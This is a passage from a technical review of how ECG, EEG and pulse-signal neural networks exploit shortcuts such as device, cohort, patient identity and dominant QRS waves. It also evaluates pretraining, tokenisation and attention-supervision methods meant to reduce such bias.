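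A network that relies on irregular rhythm would miss paced AF, but so might one that relies on atrial activity, which pacing can suppress or change. Graf and colleagues computed integrated gradients to see which part of the beat mattered. In lead V1, the scores for missed paced cases were 70.6% weaker overall than for detected ones, but only 31.1% weaker in the P-wave segment, where the evidence against AF also increased. This suggests that the network was responding to something resembling a P wave. Scoring paced AF separately for regular and irregular rhythms would test the rhythm explanation more directly.

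The labels are another weak point because they come from diagnostic codes. A patient with a pacemaker code may not have been paced during the recording, and a patient with chronic AF may have had another rhythm. Such errors could explain part of the low sensitivity even without a pacemaker. Graf and colleagues also point out that pacemakers are less common in Brazil, where the training data came from. The study therefore shows that the network fails more often in paced patients, but not that it uses pacing as a shortcut.

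If a network used pacing as a cue, signal amplitude would probably matter. Modern pacemakers emit short, low-voltage pulses that filtering or a low sampling rate can erase. The broad QRS complex that follows is much easier to detect, and conventional ECG programs sometimes misclassify it as left bundle branch block or a heart attack.

### Scoring frequencies instead of moments

Some artefacts, such as mains hum or a shifted baseline, run through the whole recording and are therefore hard to recognise on an ordinary heat map. Vielhaben and colleagues developed the frequency analysis that traced many of one ECG network's decisions to the average voltage of the beat. Their method uses the fact that any recording is a sum of sine waves. Each voltage *x*ₙ is the sum of contributions *c*ₖ(*n*) from all frequencies *k*. Starting from a heat map with a score *R*ₙ for every voltage, the method divides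 each score among the frequencies in proportion to their contributions:

*R*ₖ = Σₙ [*c*ₖ(*n*)/*x*ₙ] × *R*ₙ

The new scores add up to the same total as the old ones, and the network needs no retraining.

Vielhaben and colleagues first tested the method on a shortcut they had deliberately introduced. They trained a network to recognise spoken digits and added noise to every training recording of "zero". The network classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the speaker had said. Its heat map over time differed visibly from a normal network's only in the silence before and after the word. The frequency scores were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the researchers located the noise.

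When applied to the ECG network, the method gave the average voltage the highest score even more often in normal beats than in the whole test set. The paper calls reliance on the average a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

The average may contain some medical information. The data came as single beats padded to 1.5 seconds. If the padding consisted of zeros, a beat with an average height of 0.3 that filled 0.9 seconds would have an average of 0.18 over the whole window. A premature beat of the same height that filled only 0.6 seconds would have an average of 0.12. The network could then use the average to measure how early a beat came, which is a proper sign of a premature beat, although the average would also depend on the padding.

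The scores also depend on amplitude, because the formula multiplies by *c*ₖ. A large component can therefore score highly even if it barely differs between patients, much as gradient × input favours tall waves. Subtracting the average from every beat and measuring the loss of accuracy would show whether the network relies on that average.

### Devices and hospitals

Networks can often identify the source of an ECG. Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff trained one on 70,075 ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank, and the network identified the cohort with 93.4% accuracy. The F1 score, which is less sensitive to the cohorts' unequal sizes, was 77.1%. The researchers could not trace this ability to the ECG machines, the software, or the participants' age, sex and illnesses.

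If researchers pooled two equally large cohorts, one with a diabetes prevalence of 20% and the other 5%, a network that recognised only the cohort would reach an AUROC of 0.67 for diabetes. If the prevalence were equal, the same network would do no better than chance. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues likewise found no bias when the outcome was evenly distributed. They also found none for sex, which a network can easily detect from the ECG itself, so the cohort adds little. The risk is greatest for outcomes that are hard to detect and unevenly distributed, as they are in many proposed uses of ECG networks.

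A network may recognise a recording's source without using it for diagnosis. Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues designed a test of whether it does in *PhysioTRACE* (2026) and applied it to PTB-XL. At one recording site, 82% of the ECGs from one common device were normal, compared with 29% from another. If both devices had contributed equal numbers of ECGs, guessing normal or abnormal from the device alone would have been correct about three quarters of the time.

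The researchers took networks that others had pretrained on ECGs, kept their weights fixed, and trained two simple classifiers on each network's output. One classifier, which they call exposed, learned from the data as they were. For the other, the control, they weighted the ECGs so that device and diagnosis were unrelated. They then weighted the test ECGs in two ways, once to preserve the link between device and diagnosis and once to reverse it. With *A* as the AUROC, the measure of reliance is

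*G* = (*A*preserved − *A*reversed) for the exposed classifier − (*A*preserved − *A*reversed) for the control

Both weightings use the same patients and ECGs, so a drop in *A* cannot come from a new hospital with harder cases. Subtracting the control's drop removes any sensitivity the two classifiers share.

*G* was 0.023 for a pretrained network called ECGFounder and 0.060 for a smaller one, CLEF-Small. For two devices at another site, where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated, ECGFounder's *G* was 0.00007, so the test doesn't detect reliance when there is no association to exploit.

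However, the apparent device shortcut may largely be a shortcut based on the patients' age. A classifier that used only age, sex and the year of recording had a *G* of 0.061. The two devices had recorded different kinds of patients in different years, and an ECG contains information about age and sex.

Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could identify the device from ECGFounder's output with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 from CLEF-Small's. Yet the exposed classifier relied on the association more with CLEF-Small. A cohort-recognition score like the Danish one is therefore useful as a warning but is a poor measure of the actual harm.

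In a second experiment, Mussabayeva and colleagues tested whether a classifier for electroencephalograms (EEGs) would rely on how a recording was processed. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and each voltage is measured relative to a reference, such as the earlobes or the average of all electrodes. Recomputing a recording with a different reference changes the waveforms but not the underlying brain activity. The researchers trained a classifier on data in which one reference usually accompanied abnormal EEGs. Reversing this link reduced its AUROC by about 0.2 but did not affect the control classifier. Switching the reference alone changed the exposed classifier's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control. Because the researchers created this link themselves, the experiment shows that a processing choice can become a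 shortcut, but not how often this happens in practice.

Pooled ECG collections contain similar clues. ECGBench's *physionet cinc challenge 2021* describes a widely used set of 88,253 recordings from several sources. Most have 500 voltage readings per second, but 516 have 1,000 and 74 have 257, and their lengths range from 5 seconds to 30 minutes. If a program pads the short recordings with a flat line, the padding could reveal the source and, through it, the likely diagnosis. The catalogue does not measure whether networks use these differences. According to the catalogue, the set also overlaps with PTB-XL and CPSC2018, so training on the pooled data includes recordings from those supposedly separate test sets.

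Mixing every data source into both the training and test sets hides such shortcuts. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) reports that this common procedure overestimates performance on new sources, whereas holding out one source at a time gives estimates with close to zero bias.

### The same patient in training and test data

The overestimate can be much larger when the same patients appear in the training and test data. EEG researchers often cut a recording of several minutes into windows of a few seconds, then randomly assign the windows to training or testing. A network can then learn to recognise each person and recall that person's diagnosis.

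Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured the effect in 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Five minutes of EEG gave up to 150 windows per person. Holding out a random tenth of the windows for testing still left about 135 windows from each person in the training set. The researchers repeated the comparison for epileptic seizures in 14 patients. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, did the same for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 121 children and Parkinson's disease in 149 adults. Aggul's figures in the table are balanced accuracies, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 50% in every row.

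| Study | Task | Windows split at random | Patients kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's disease | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Seizures | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Aggul | ADHD | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's disease | 92.0% | 56.2% |

For Alzheimer's disease, the 95% confidence interval when training and test patients were separate runs from 43.1% to 64.8%, so the network may have learned nothing about the disease that applies to new people. The drop was smaller for seizures. Every patient contributed windows with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient did not show whether a window contained a seizure. The network could still learn what a seizure looks like in a particular patient, which would help only if that patient also appeared in the test.

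The amplitude mechanism cannot explain Aggul's result, because Aggul used a random forest for this comparison instead of a neural network. A random forest combines many decision trees, which compare measurements with thresholds, so multiplying a measurement by ten in every recording would make no difference. The shortcut arises entirely from how the windows were divided.

Removing obvious artefacts does not solve the problem either. In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 models, including some to recognise Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. For these two tasks, they first removed signals that software classified, with at least 90% probability, as coming from the eyes, muscles or other sources outside the brain. When the same patients appeared in the training and test data, three of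 their four network designs still came close to 100% on both tasks. When the patients were separate, the best median balanced accuracy was 85.4% for Parkinson's disease and 58.1% for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease, another dementia and healthy people, where guessing would give 33%.

Del Pup and colleagues also identified a subtler leak. Developers often stop training when accuracy on held-out people no longer improves, then report the accuracy on those same people. Measured this way, a large network called DeepConvNet looked best for both diseases. When the researchers used different people for stopping and for testing, the smallest of the four networks did best. A leak can therefore cause researchers to choose the wrong model as well as overstate its accuracy.

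EEGs still seem to contain useful information despite the low scores for new patients. In Aggul's study, the best neural network reached 73.2% for ADHD when no child appeared in both the training and test data. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* reports 72.7% for a compact network. Both results are clearly above chance, though they are not independent because they come from the same dataset.

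Brookshire and colleagues reviewed 63 papers and found that only 17 (27%) had clearly kept the patients in the training and test sets separate. ECG studies that cut long recordings into excerpts, as Grabowski and colleagues did, also risk putting the same patient in both sets.

### When recording order stands in for the stimulus

A network can use recording time as a shortcut, as well as patient identity, because EEG windows recorded close together in time resemble each other. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) attributes this to slow drift in the voltage, changes in electrical contact between electrode and skin, and the background state of the brain.

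These similarities may explain a result from Spampinato and colleagues, who reported that a network could recognise, with 82.9% accuracy, which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Six volunteers each saw 2,000 photographs for half a second apiece. All 50 photographs of one kind appeared in a single block, followed by a ten-second pause. Data from the same block went into both the training and test sets, so the network could succeed by recognising the block.

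Li, Johansen and colleagues, in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, tested this explanation on the original data and on new recordings from six other volunteers. In the original data, a classifier needed only one millisecond of signal from a random moment after the photograph appeared, which is hard to reconcile with a brain response that unfolds over time. Accuracy fell to chance when they trained on five volunteers and tested on the sixth, although this could also be because brain responses differ too much between people. When they reran the published code, accuracy was about 93%, but removing slow changes in voltage reduced it to between 29.7% and 32.4%, depending on the filter.

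In the new recordings, Li and colleagues showed the photographs in random order, and every classifier they tried performed at chance. They then gave all the photographs in a block the same arbitrary label, although each block now mixed different objects. Without a filter for slow changes in the signal, the classifiers predicted these labels almost perfectly. The labels had no connection to what the volunteers saw, so the classifiers must have recognised the blocks.

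*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, a 2020 reply, disputes how far this applies to the original experiment. It argues that correlations in EEG last for seconds rather than minutes. In its own version of the arbitrary-label test, the blocks inflated accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in the data of Li and colleagues. The reply attributes the larger effect to that study's design, including its long sessions. Li and colleagues recorded for about 23 minutes without a break, while the original researchers split the same time into four sessions.

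Long sessions may well have strengthened the effect in the new recordings, but they cannot explain why filtering lowered accuracy on the original ones. The remaining accuracy of about 30% is far above the 2.5% expected from guessing. It could come from the photographs or from differences between blocks that the filter did not remove. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using the original data, because each volunteer saw each kind of object in only one block. They would need to show each kind in several blocks and test the network on blocks not used in training.

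The order of presentation created the shortcut. Slow drift also occurred when the photographs came in random order, but then it did not help predict them. The drift's amplitude probably contributes, since it can be larger than the brain's response to a photograph, but it may only have made the shortcut easier to learn.

### Blinks and muscle activity

Blinks and muscle contractions are the closest EEG equivalent of the QRS complex. A blink can produce a voltage at the front of the scalp several times as large as the brain activity there, with much the same shape each time. If the blink were five times as large as an equally predictive brain signal, the calculation for the invented classifier would give it a head start of 25 to 1, even after each channel was standardised.

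Large signals from blinks or muscle activity help a network classify EEG recordings only if they also differ between the groups. In Parkinson's disease they often do, because patients tend to blink less and may have a tremor. A network could then identify some patients without using any brain activity. Because reduced blinking and tremor are real signs of the disease, the network might still work in a new hospital, but it could fail when patients close their eyes or when medication controls the tremor. A researcher could also wrongly take the network's accuracy as evidence of a change in the brain.

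It is less clear how much EEG networks depend on such artefacts. Del Pup and colleagues cite earlier work in which extensive cleaning reduced accuracy by more than 10% compared with minimal filtering. Accuracy could have fallen because the networks relied on blinks, or because the cleaning mistakenly removed brain signals they relied on. A better test would add blinks from one group's recordings to the other's and measure how the predictions change.

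### Pulse signals have no P wave

Photoplethysmography (PPG), the method used in most smartwatches, records the pulse by shining light into the skin and measuring how much returns. This amount varies as each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels, so the resulting wave reflects the blood that the ventricles pump out. It contains no P wave or fibrillatory waves, because these are electrical signals from the atria and the sensor is optical.

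A PPG network therefore has to detect AF from the timing and shape of the pulse, which are closely related. After a short interval, the ventricles have had less time to fill, so they pump less blood and the next pulse is weaker. In AF, the irregular intervals make the pulse heights irregular too, but frequent premature beats can have the same effect. A visible P wave on an ECG can correct a false impression of AF from the rhythm, but in a PPG recording, pulse timing and height are likely to lead the network to the same wrong answer.

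Even an optimal classifier would have to rely on irregular timing, so doing so is not a bias in the sense of Hermann and colleagues. Failures on other irregular rhythms come from the limits of the signal. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 people who wear a watch have AF and another 50 have frequent premature beats. A rule that flagged every irregular pulse would find all 20, but 50 of its 70 alarms would be false. The same rule would miss AF in a patient whose pacemaker keeps the pulse regular.

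The closest measured example is an ECG network that Zannini and colleagues restricted largely to rhythm. Its false alarms occurred mainly on very irregular beats. Its false-alarm rate does not apply to smartwatches, because most wearers are healthier than the patients in that test, but the cause of the errors would be the same.

A longer recording should help distinguish premature beats from AF, because premature beats often interrupt an otherwise regular pulse, whereas the irregularity of AF usually persists. In *HiMAE*, Lee, Tanade and colleagues (2025) pretrained a PPG network on some 80,000 hours of recordings from 47,644 people, using ten-second windows that each contain only about ten beats at a resting heart rate.

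The way PPG data are collected can also introduce shortcuts. Lee and colleagues used recordings from seven studies and seven kinds of device. If one study had recruited sicker people and given them a particular watch, traces from that watch could predict illness, as the recording device did in PTB-XL. The team also kept only segments that passed an automatic quality check. This removes movement artefacts, which can be much larger than the pulse and therefore easy for a network to learn. But a check that requires successive pulses to look alike could also reject AF as noise, leaving too few irregular recordings for a network to learn the difference.

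## Changing pretraining and architecture

A network trained on diagnoses can reduce its training loss without learning to use the P wave if another feature predicts the labels. Researchers have tried to change this by pretraining networks on tasks that involve every wave and by building knowledge about heartbeats into the network's design. Both approaches often raise accuracy, but there is little direct evidence that they make a network depend less on the QRS complex.

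### Filling in hidden segments

A masked autoencoder learns from unlabelled ECGs by reconstructing hidden parts of the signal. *TRACE* (Panchumarthi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical version. It cuts each lead of a ten-second ECG into 100 patches of 0.1 seconds and hides 75% of the 1,200 patches at random. An encoder converts the visible patches into lists of numbers, and a smaller network, the decoder, predicts the missing voltages from these lists. Training penalises differences between the predicted and true voltages only in the hidden patches.

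The researchers then discard the decoder and use the encoder for diagnosis. In linear probing, they keep the encoder's weights fixed and train a simple classifier on its output. In fine-tuning, they continue training all the weights on labelled ECGs.

Pretraining a network to reconstruct ECG signals could make it represent small waves, because reconstructing the QRS complex perfectly does not reduce the error at a missing P wave. In a classifier, by contrast, a QRS feature that fits the labels leaves little error from which to learn the P wave.

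Amplitude still matters, however. Grabowski and colleagues' networks mainly reproduced the QRS complex when filling gaps, possibly because squared error penalises a missed tall wave much more heavily than a missed short one. Panchumarthi and colleagues use absolute error, which makes the penalty for missing a wave proportional to its height. The gradient at each predicted voltage then has the same size however large the error is, so each voltage in a missed P wave influences the weights as strongly as each voltage in a missed R peak.

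Small waves also differ in how predictable they are. Under squared error, the best prediction for a hidden voltage is its average given the visible patches. A normal P wave comes at a steady distance before each QRS complex, so the network can infer it from neighbouring beats. Fibrillatory waves, which replace P waves in atrial fibrillation (AF), are irregular. Unless another lead shows them at the same moment, the best prediction is close to a flat line, and representing them does little to reduce the error. Masked pretraining may therefore help more with P waves than with fibrillatory waves.

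Researchers can check this by scoring each wave separately. *BeatFlow-ECG* (2026), which reconstructs ECGs from wearable signals such as the pulse, scores waves separately because the QRS complex can dominate a correlation over the whole recording. *ImputeECG* (2026), which completes partial recordings, reports separate errors for the P wave, QRS complex and T wave. *LVCG* (2026) measures errors in intervals, including the PR interval, which depends on finding the P wave.

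### How LEAST works

Xu and colleagues designed LEAST, which extends a masked autoencoder, to reduce simplicity bias. They pretrained it on 1.53 million ECGs from China, the United States and Brazil.

Each ten-second ECG enters as 1,000 voltages in each of twelve leads. A small convolutional network converts these into *n* = 125 patches, each described by 256 numbers. The first new component then applies a Fourier transform along the sequence of patches:

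*Z*[*k*] = Σₜ *z*[*t*] e^(−2πi*kt*/*n*)

Here *z*[*t*] is the description of patch *t*, and *Z*[*k*] measures how strongly the descriptions vary at frequency *k*. Learned filters strengthen or weaken each frequency:

*Z̃* = *Z* ⊙ (*ZW*K)

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and *W* and *K* contain learned weights. Because *Z* also appears inside the brackets, the filtering depends on the recording. An inverse Fourier transform turns the result back into a sequence over time, *ẑ*.

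In parallel, self-attention combines information from different patches directly and produces a second sequence, *z*ₐ. The network mixes the two with a learned weight *w* between 0 and 1:

*z*_fused = *wẑ* + (1 − *w*)*z*ₐ

The Fourier transform acts on descriptions of patches, not on voltages. A full recording has 12.5 patches per second, so the transform covers frequencies only up to 6.25 Hz. A heart rate of 60 beats per minute appears at 1 Hz, so the component is well suited to rhythm. Any detail shorter than a patch must already be in the 256 numbers that describe the patch. The filters therefore do not single out P waves by their frequency in the ECG.

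The second component compares the encoder with the decoder. Each consists of a series of processing blocks, 12 in the encoder and 8 in the decoder. For selected blocks, Xu and colleagues average the output over all patches of a recording and call this average a prototype. Learned linear layers bring the encoder and decoder prototypes, *P* and *P*′, to the same size. The full loss is

L = L_rec + (1/|H|) Σ ‖*P*_b − *P*′_b′‖²

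where L_rec is the reconstruction error in the hidden patches and H is the set of paired blocks *b* and *b*′. Early encoder blocks are partners of early decoder blocks, and late ones of late ones. The aim is to preserve both coarse and fine features.

This term may not protect small waves. Averaging over the recording can preserve the presence of P waves if the encoder has already detected them, but it discards their position. The term would also be zero if both linear layers always output zero, whatever the encoder had learned. Experiments are needed to determine whether the term helps.

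### What the gains come from

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained network on CPSC2018 and PTB-XL and compared it with a network trained on labels.

| Training | CPSC2018 F1 | PTB-XL AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 77.00% | 0.924 |
| Plain masked autoencoder | 84.50% | 0.930 |
| With Fourier filters only | 84.83% | 0.935 |
| With prototypes only | 84.65% | 0.933 |
| LEAST | 85.19% | 0.936 |

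On CPSC2018, LEAST scored 8.19 points higher than supervised training. Plain masked-autoencoder pretraining accounted for 7.50 of those points, and the two new components added only 0.69. On PTB-XL, the gain was much smaller, and pretraining and the new components each contributed about half of it.

The improvement on CPSC2018 appeared only after fine-tuning. With the encoder's weights fixed, the F1 score was 76.11% for the plain masked autoencoder and 76.49% for LEAST, both slightly below supervised training. If pretraining did teach the encoder to represent small waves, a simple classifier could make little use of them, at least on this test. Pretraining may instead have given the network a better starting point for learning from labels.

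Higher accuracy does not show which features improved, because a network that measured RR intervals more precisely or handled noise better would also score higher. LEAST was slightly better than the plain masked autoencoder at locating R peaks, with an F1 score of 99.71% compared with 99.46%. This was the only task in the study that tested a particular wave, and the R peak is part of the dominant QRS complex.

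The evidence for reduced bias consists of class activation maps for sample recordings, including one with AF. The maps for LEAST highlight more of the beat outside the QRS complex than those for other pretrained networks. This could mean that LEAST uses small waves more, but the maps have the same weaknesses as the one Xu and colleagues used to diagnose the bias. It would be more informative to blank the P-wave interval in the inputs to both the supervised network and LEAST, with suitable controls, and to report separate scores for first-degree AV block.

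### Copying one lead from another

Pretraining a network to reconstruct hidden leads can also introduce a shortcut. The six limb leads come from a few electrodes, so any two of them determine the other four. For example, lead II is the sum of leads I and III. If lead III is hidden while I and II are visible, the network can reconstruct it by subtracting lead I from lead II. It would then reproduce the P waves in lead III accurately without having learned anything about them.

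Qin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-ECG*, designed a masking scheme to prevent this. They divide the recording into patches of 0.3 seconds and choose what to hide separately for each patch position:

1. With a probability of 50%, they hide all twelve leads.
2. Otherwise, they leave four randomly chosen leads visible and hide the other eight.
3. They exclude each of those eight from the penalty with a probability of 20%, so the network gains nothing by copying it.

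The loss is the squared error over the remaining hidden patches. On average, the encoder receives about 17% of the patches and has to reconstruct 77%.

The first step prevents copying between leads, because no lead is visible at that moment. The other two only partly prevent it. When four of the twelve leads are visible, there is a 73% chance that at least two are limb leads, and the network can then calculate the remaining limb leads. Scaling each lead separately makes the coefficients in this calculation vary between recordings, but they stay constant within each recording. Most of these limb leads also still count towards the penalty.

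The masking scheme on its own nevertheless raised the AUROC on PTB-XL from 0.923 to 0.937, and adding a new form of data augmentation raised it to 0.942. However, hiding all leads 80% of the time made performance considerably worse.

Qin and colleagues also show one reconstructed ECG in which their method preserved the P and T waves better than ST-MEM, an earlier masked autoencoder from *Guiding Masked Representation Learning to Capture Spatio-Temporal Relationship of Electrocardiogram* (2024). This example is more relevant than a higher AUROC because it directly concerns small waves, but reconstruction errors measured over many patients would be much stronger evidence.

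### Heartbeats as units

Transformers process their input as a sequence of units called tokens. If each token is a fixed 100 ms patch, a P wave of median duration (110 ms) can't fit into one. Even with 300 ms patches, a boundary cuts through about 37% of P waves of that duration.

*BEAT-Net* (Ma, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides the ECG into heartbeats. It finds the QRS complexes in one lead and cuts a fixed window around each of them in all leads. A convolutional network analyses the shape of each beat, and further layers add information about which lead it came from and when it occurred. A transformer then combines the beats, and no part of the model is pretrained.

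BEAT-Net had an AUROC of 0.924 on PTB-XL, compared with 0.925 for a convolutional network with about three times as many weights. On the labels that describe waveform shape, BEAT-Net reached 0.901, compared with 0.832 for HeartLang, a much larger pretrained network that also uses heartbeats as tokens. HeartLang did better on rhythm, at 0.965 compared with 0.952. The comparison on shape gave BEAT-Net an advantage, because Ma and colleagues trained all of its weights but kept HeartLang's fixed.

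Centring each window on the QRS complex puts a normal P wave at nearly the same place in every token, which should make a missing P wave or a long PR interval easier to detect. But this design makes the network depend on the QRS complex, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that QRS detection can fail in severe rhythm disorders and noisy recordings. The window can also cut off the P wave when the PR interval is long. If it began 250 ms before the R peak, it would miss most of a P wave that started 300 ms before the QRS complex.

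P waves without a following QRS complex, as in some forms of AV block, are even harder to detect. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning Framework for Multivariate Time Series* (2026) shows one such recording, in which some P waves also overlap T waves. The network's channel encoder, which extracts local features, was enough to mark every P wave. The full network's signal was too weak for the P waves that overlap T waves, possibly because its self-attention layers smoothed out local detail. This is a single selected example, but it suggests that a network can detect a small wave in its early layers and lose that information in later ones.

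Li, Bonassi and colleagues, in *On the role of the tokenizer in ECG transformer models*, replaced the fixed patches used as tokens in several existing transformers with either whole heartbeats or the individual time points of a median beat, and tested the models on CPSC2018. iTransformer had an average AUROC of 0.705 with fixed patches and improved by more than 30%. This must be a relative gain, since 30 percentage points would take the AUROC above 1. Two other transformers improved by more than 14%.

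These gains show that some transformers work poorly with fixed patches. An LSTM, an older type of sequence network, already reached 0.965 in the same study, so the gains are not evidence that heartbeat tokens correct a bias towards the QRS complex. A good score with the median beat would only mean that beat shape was enough for much of the task.

### Altered copies and physiological similarity

Contrastive pretraining teaches a network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same ECG and different outputs for different ECGs. The versions are usually altered copies, and the network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. If researchers blank out a stretch containing ST elevation in one copy, the network can match the two outputs only by disregarding the elevation.

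Panchumarthi and colleagues suggest that such alterations explain why many networks pretrained on signals alone perform poorly. Cropping a recording or blanking part of it could make a network insensitive to ST elevation or QRS width. The mechanism is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the alterations, and their comparison gives it mixed support. With fixed weights, their masked autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.862 on five broad PTB-XL categories, compared with 0.735 for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, but ST-MEM, which also learns by filling in hidden patches, reached only 0.714.

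TRACE adds a different kind of contrastive training, which matches each ECG to its cardiologist's report. This raised the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.926 with fixed weights, but only from 0.925 to 0.933 after fine-tuning. Reports can name findings that depend on small waves, such as first-degree AV block, so they might direct the network to those waves. But they also name QRS findings such as bundle branch block, and the overall scores do not show which kind of finding benefited.

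Qin and colleagues use contrastive training to make a network's output for an ECG with parts hidden match the output for a complete but altered copy. To make the copy, they learn an importance score for each frequency and add noise only to the less important half. But the P wave and QRS complex overlap in frequency, so protecting a frequency does not specifically protect the P wave.

In *Domain Knowledge is Power*, Maghsoodi, Nassar and colleagues (2025) use medical measurements to choose which ECGs to pair. They argue that ordinary masking may lead a network to reconstruct unimportant detail while missing subtle changes in the P wave. Their method, PhysioCLR, calculates up to 150 measurements per ECG, including wave heights, wave durations and the intervals between beats. It treats ECGs with similar measurements as matching pairs, even if they come from different patients, to avoid teaching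 the network to separate two people with the same heart condition.

The method also creates altered copies by cutting the ECG at each R peak and shuffling the pieces. Each P wave keeps its distance from the following R peak, and the set of RR intervals stays the same. But the order of the intervals changes, which destroys patterns such as a PR interval that lengthens from beat to beat until a QRS complex is missing. The cuts pass through the QRS complexes, so a complex in the shuffled ECG can combine the first half of a normal complex with the second half of an abnormal one.

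A third component adds a reconstruction penalty for peaks. The program smooths the signal over 100 ms, finds peaks above a prominence threshold, and compares their values by squared error. Low P waves may fall below the threshold, and tall peaks still influence the penalty most.

PhysioCLR reached an AUROC of 0.856 on the Chapman collection and 0.776 on Georgia, compared with 0.821 and 0.729 for the best competing method. For AF in intensive care, it reached 0.922 compared with 0.901. The abstract reports an average improvement of 12% over the strongest competitor, but the average from these figures is about 4%. The results support the method as a whole but don't show that the network uses P waves more.

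### What the usual benchmarks can detect

Most of these claims rest on the same few test collections. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on pretrained ECG networks and found that 25 used at least one of PTB-XL, CPSC2018 and CSN. They then compared five pretrained networks with an untrained convolutional network with random weights. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

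| Network | PTB-XL, five broad categories | PTB-XL, rhythm | CPSC2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.861 | 0.787 | 0.850 |
| CLOCS | 0.821 | 0.810 | 0.802 |
| HeartLang | 0.824 | 0.854 | 0.849 |
| MERL | 0.901 | 0.903 | 0.927 |
| KED | 0.909 | 0.959 | 0.952 |
| D-BETA | 0.893 | 0.968 | 0.958 |

The random network outperformed CLOCS and HeartLang on the five broad categories and did at least as well as them on CPSC2018. Those two models had learned from signals alone, while the other three had also used written reports. Further random convolutional networks with different settings averaged 0.87 on the broad categories and 0.86 on CPSC2018, so the first network's result was not due to luck.

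The random network had an AUROC of 0.973 for complete left bundle branch block. Berger and colleagues suggest that the relevant signal is so obvious that random filters do not destroy it. A wide QRS complex is one such signal. A network that represents small waves poorly can still score well on a benchmark with many such diagnoses. The rhythm labels are harder, but a network can improve on those by measuring RR intervals better.

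Averaging makes an improvement in one diagnosis hard to see. If a method raised the F1 score for first-degree AV block by 6 points and left the other eight CPSC2018 categories unchanged, the average would rise by 0.67 points. LEAST gained almost exactly that much over the plain masked autoencoder. The same average gain could also come from small improvements in detecting bundle branch block and premature ventricular beats. Of the papers that Berger and colleagues reviewed, 36% did not report results for individual tasks.

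Sampling error is another problem. KED's 95% confidence interval on the broad PTB-XL categories runs from 0.902 to 0.915, twice as wide as the 0.006 difference between LEAST and the plain masked autoencoder. A paired comparison on the same patients could detect a smaller difference than separate intervals suggest, but 43% of the papers gave no confidence intervals for their main results.

Scores from different papers are even less comparable. For CLOCS with fixed weights on the five broad categories, Panchumarthi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.763, while Berger and colleagues report 0.821. This difference is larger than many of the gains reported for new methods.

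Rare diagnoses can also change which network appears best. Four of the PTB-XL labels for waveform shape have fewer than ten positive cases in the test set. MERL had the highest average when these labels were included, but KED had the highest when they were excluded. Berger and colleagues recommend excluding labels with so few cases, reporting the others individually with confidence intervals, and including a random network as a baseline.

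These changes would make a real improvement easier to detect but would not by themselves reveal a shortcut. A network could score well on first-degree AV block by using features that accompany it, such as an older patient's QRS complex. Excluding rare labels could also remove some of the conduction disorders in which P waves and QRS complexes separate. A benchmark for this bias would need enough cases of those disorders to score them reliably, as well as cases of AF with a regular rhythm and irregular rhythms without AF.

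## Guiding what a model uses through labels, penalties and data

Pretraining can make small waves easier for a network to use, but a diagnostic label still doesn't show which wave supports the diagnosis. Researchers can add that information by marking the relevant part of the ECG or by weighting patients differently during training. They can also correct a trained network once they have found a shortcut. Nearly all of these remedies require knowing which feature is wrong for which diagnosis. Researchers developed most of them for images and have tried only a few on ECGs.

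### Marking where to look

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *IECG*, trained a transformer on more than 800,000 ECGs and their written reports. Nobody had marked the abnormal waves in these recordings, so the researchers wrote a program that derives the marks from clinical criteria:

1. A separate network finds the P wave, QRS complex and T wave in every beat. In a test, its F1 score was 96.7% for the start of the P wave and 99.9% for the start of the QRS complex.
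2. The program flags every wave or interval outside its normal limits, such as a PR interval above 200 ms or a QRS complex longer than 120 ms. If there is no P wave between a T wave and the next QRS complex, it flags the third quarter of that gap, roughly where the P wave should be.
3. The program looks up the criteria for the diagnosis in the report and keeps only the flags that match. For first-degree AV block, it keeps long PR intervals and discards changes in the ST segment.

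The second stage gives a missing P wave a location, which a heat map based on multiplying by the voltage cannot do.

Training then compares the marks with the network's attention. The ECG enters as patches of 100 ms. If the program has marked *k* of them, the target *p*ₙ is 1/*k* for each marked patch and zero for the rest. With *A*ₙ as the attention on patch *n*, combined over all layers, the penalty is

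L_attn = Σₙ *p*ₙ log(*p*ₙ/*A*ₙ)

The penalty equals −log *s* when a share *s* of the attention is spread evenly over the marked patches, so it is 0.69 when they receive half of the attention and 2.30 when they receive a tenth. Nguyen and colleagues give this penalty a weight of 0.5 and add it to two other losses, one for matching each ECG to its report and one for generating the report's text.

They tested the result on 190 abnormal ECGs from PTB-XL in which two cardiologists had marked the abnormal regions. The localisation AUROC below is the probability that a random point inside those regions gets more attention than a random point outside them.

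| | Localisation AUROC | Diagnostic AUROC, all of PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Same network without the attention penalty | 0.613 | 0.921 |
| The program's marks alone | 0.701 | |
| IECG | 0.756 | 0.920 |

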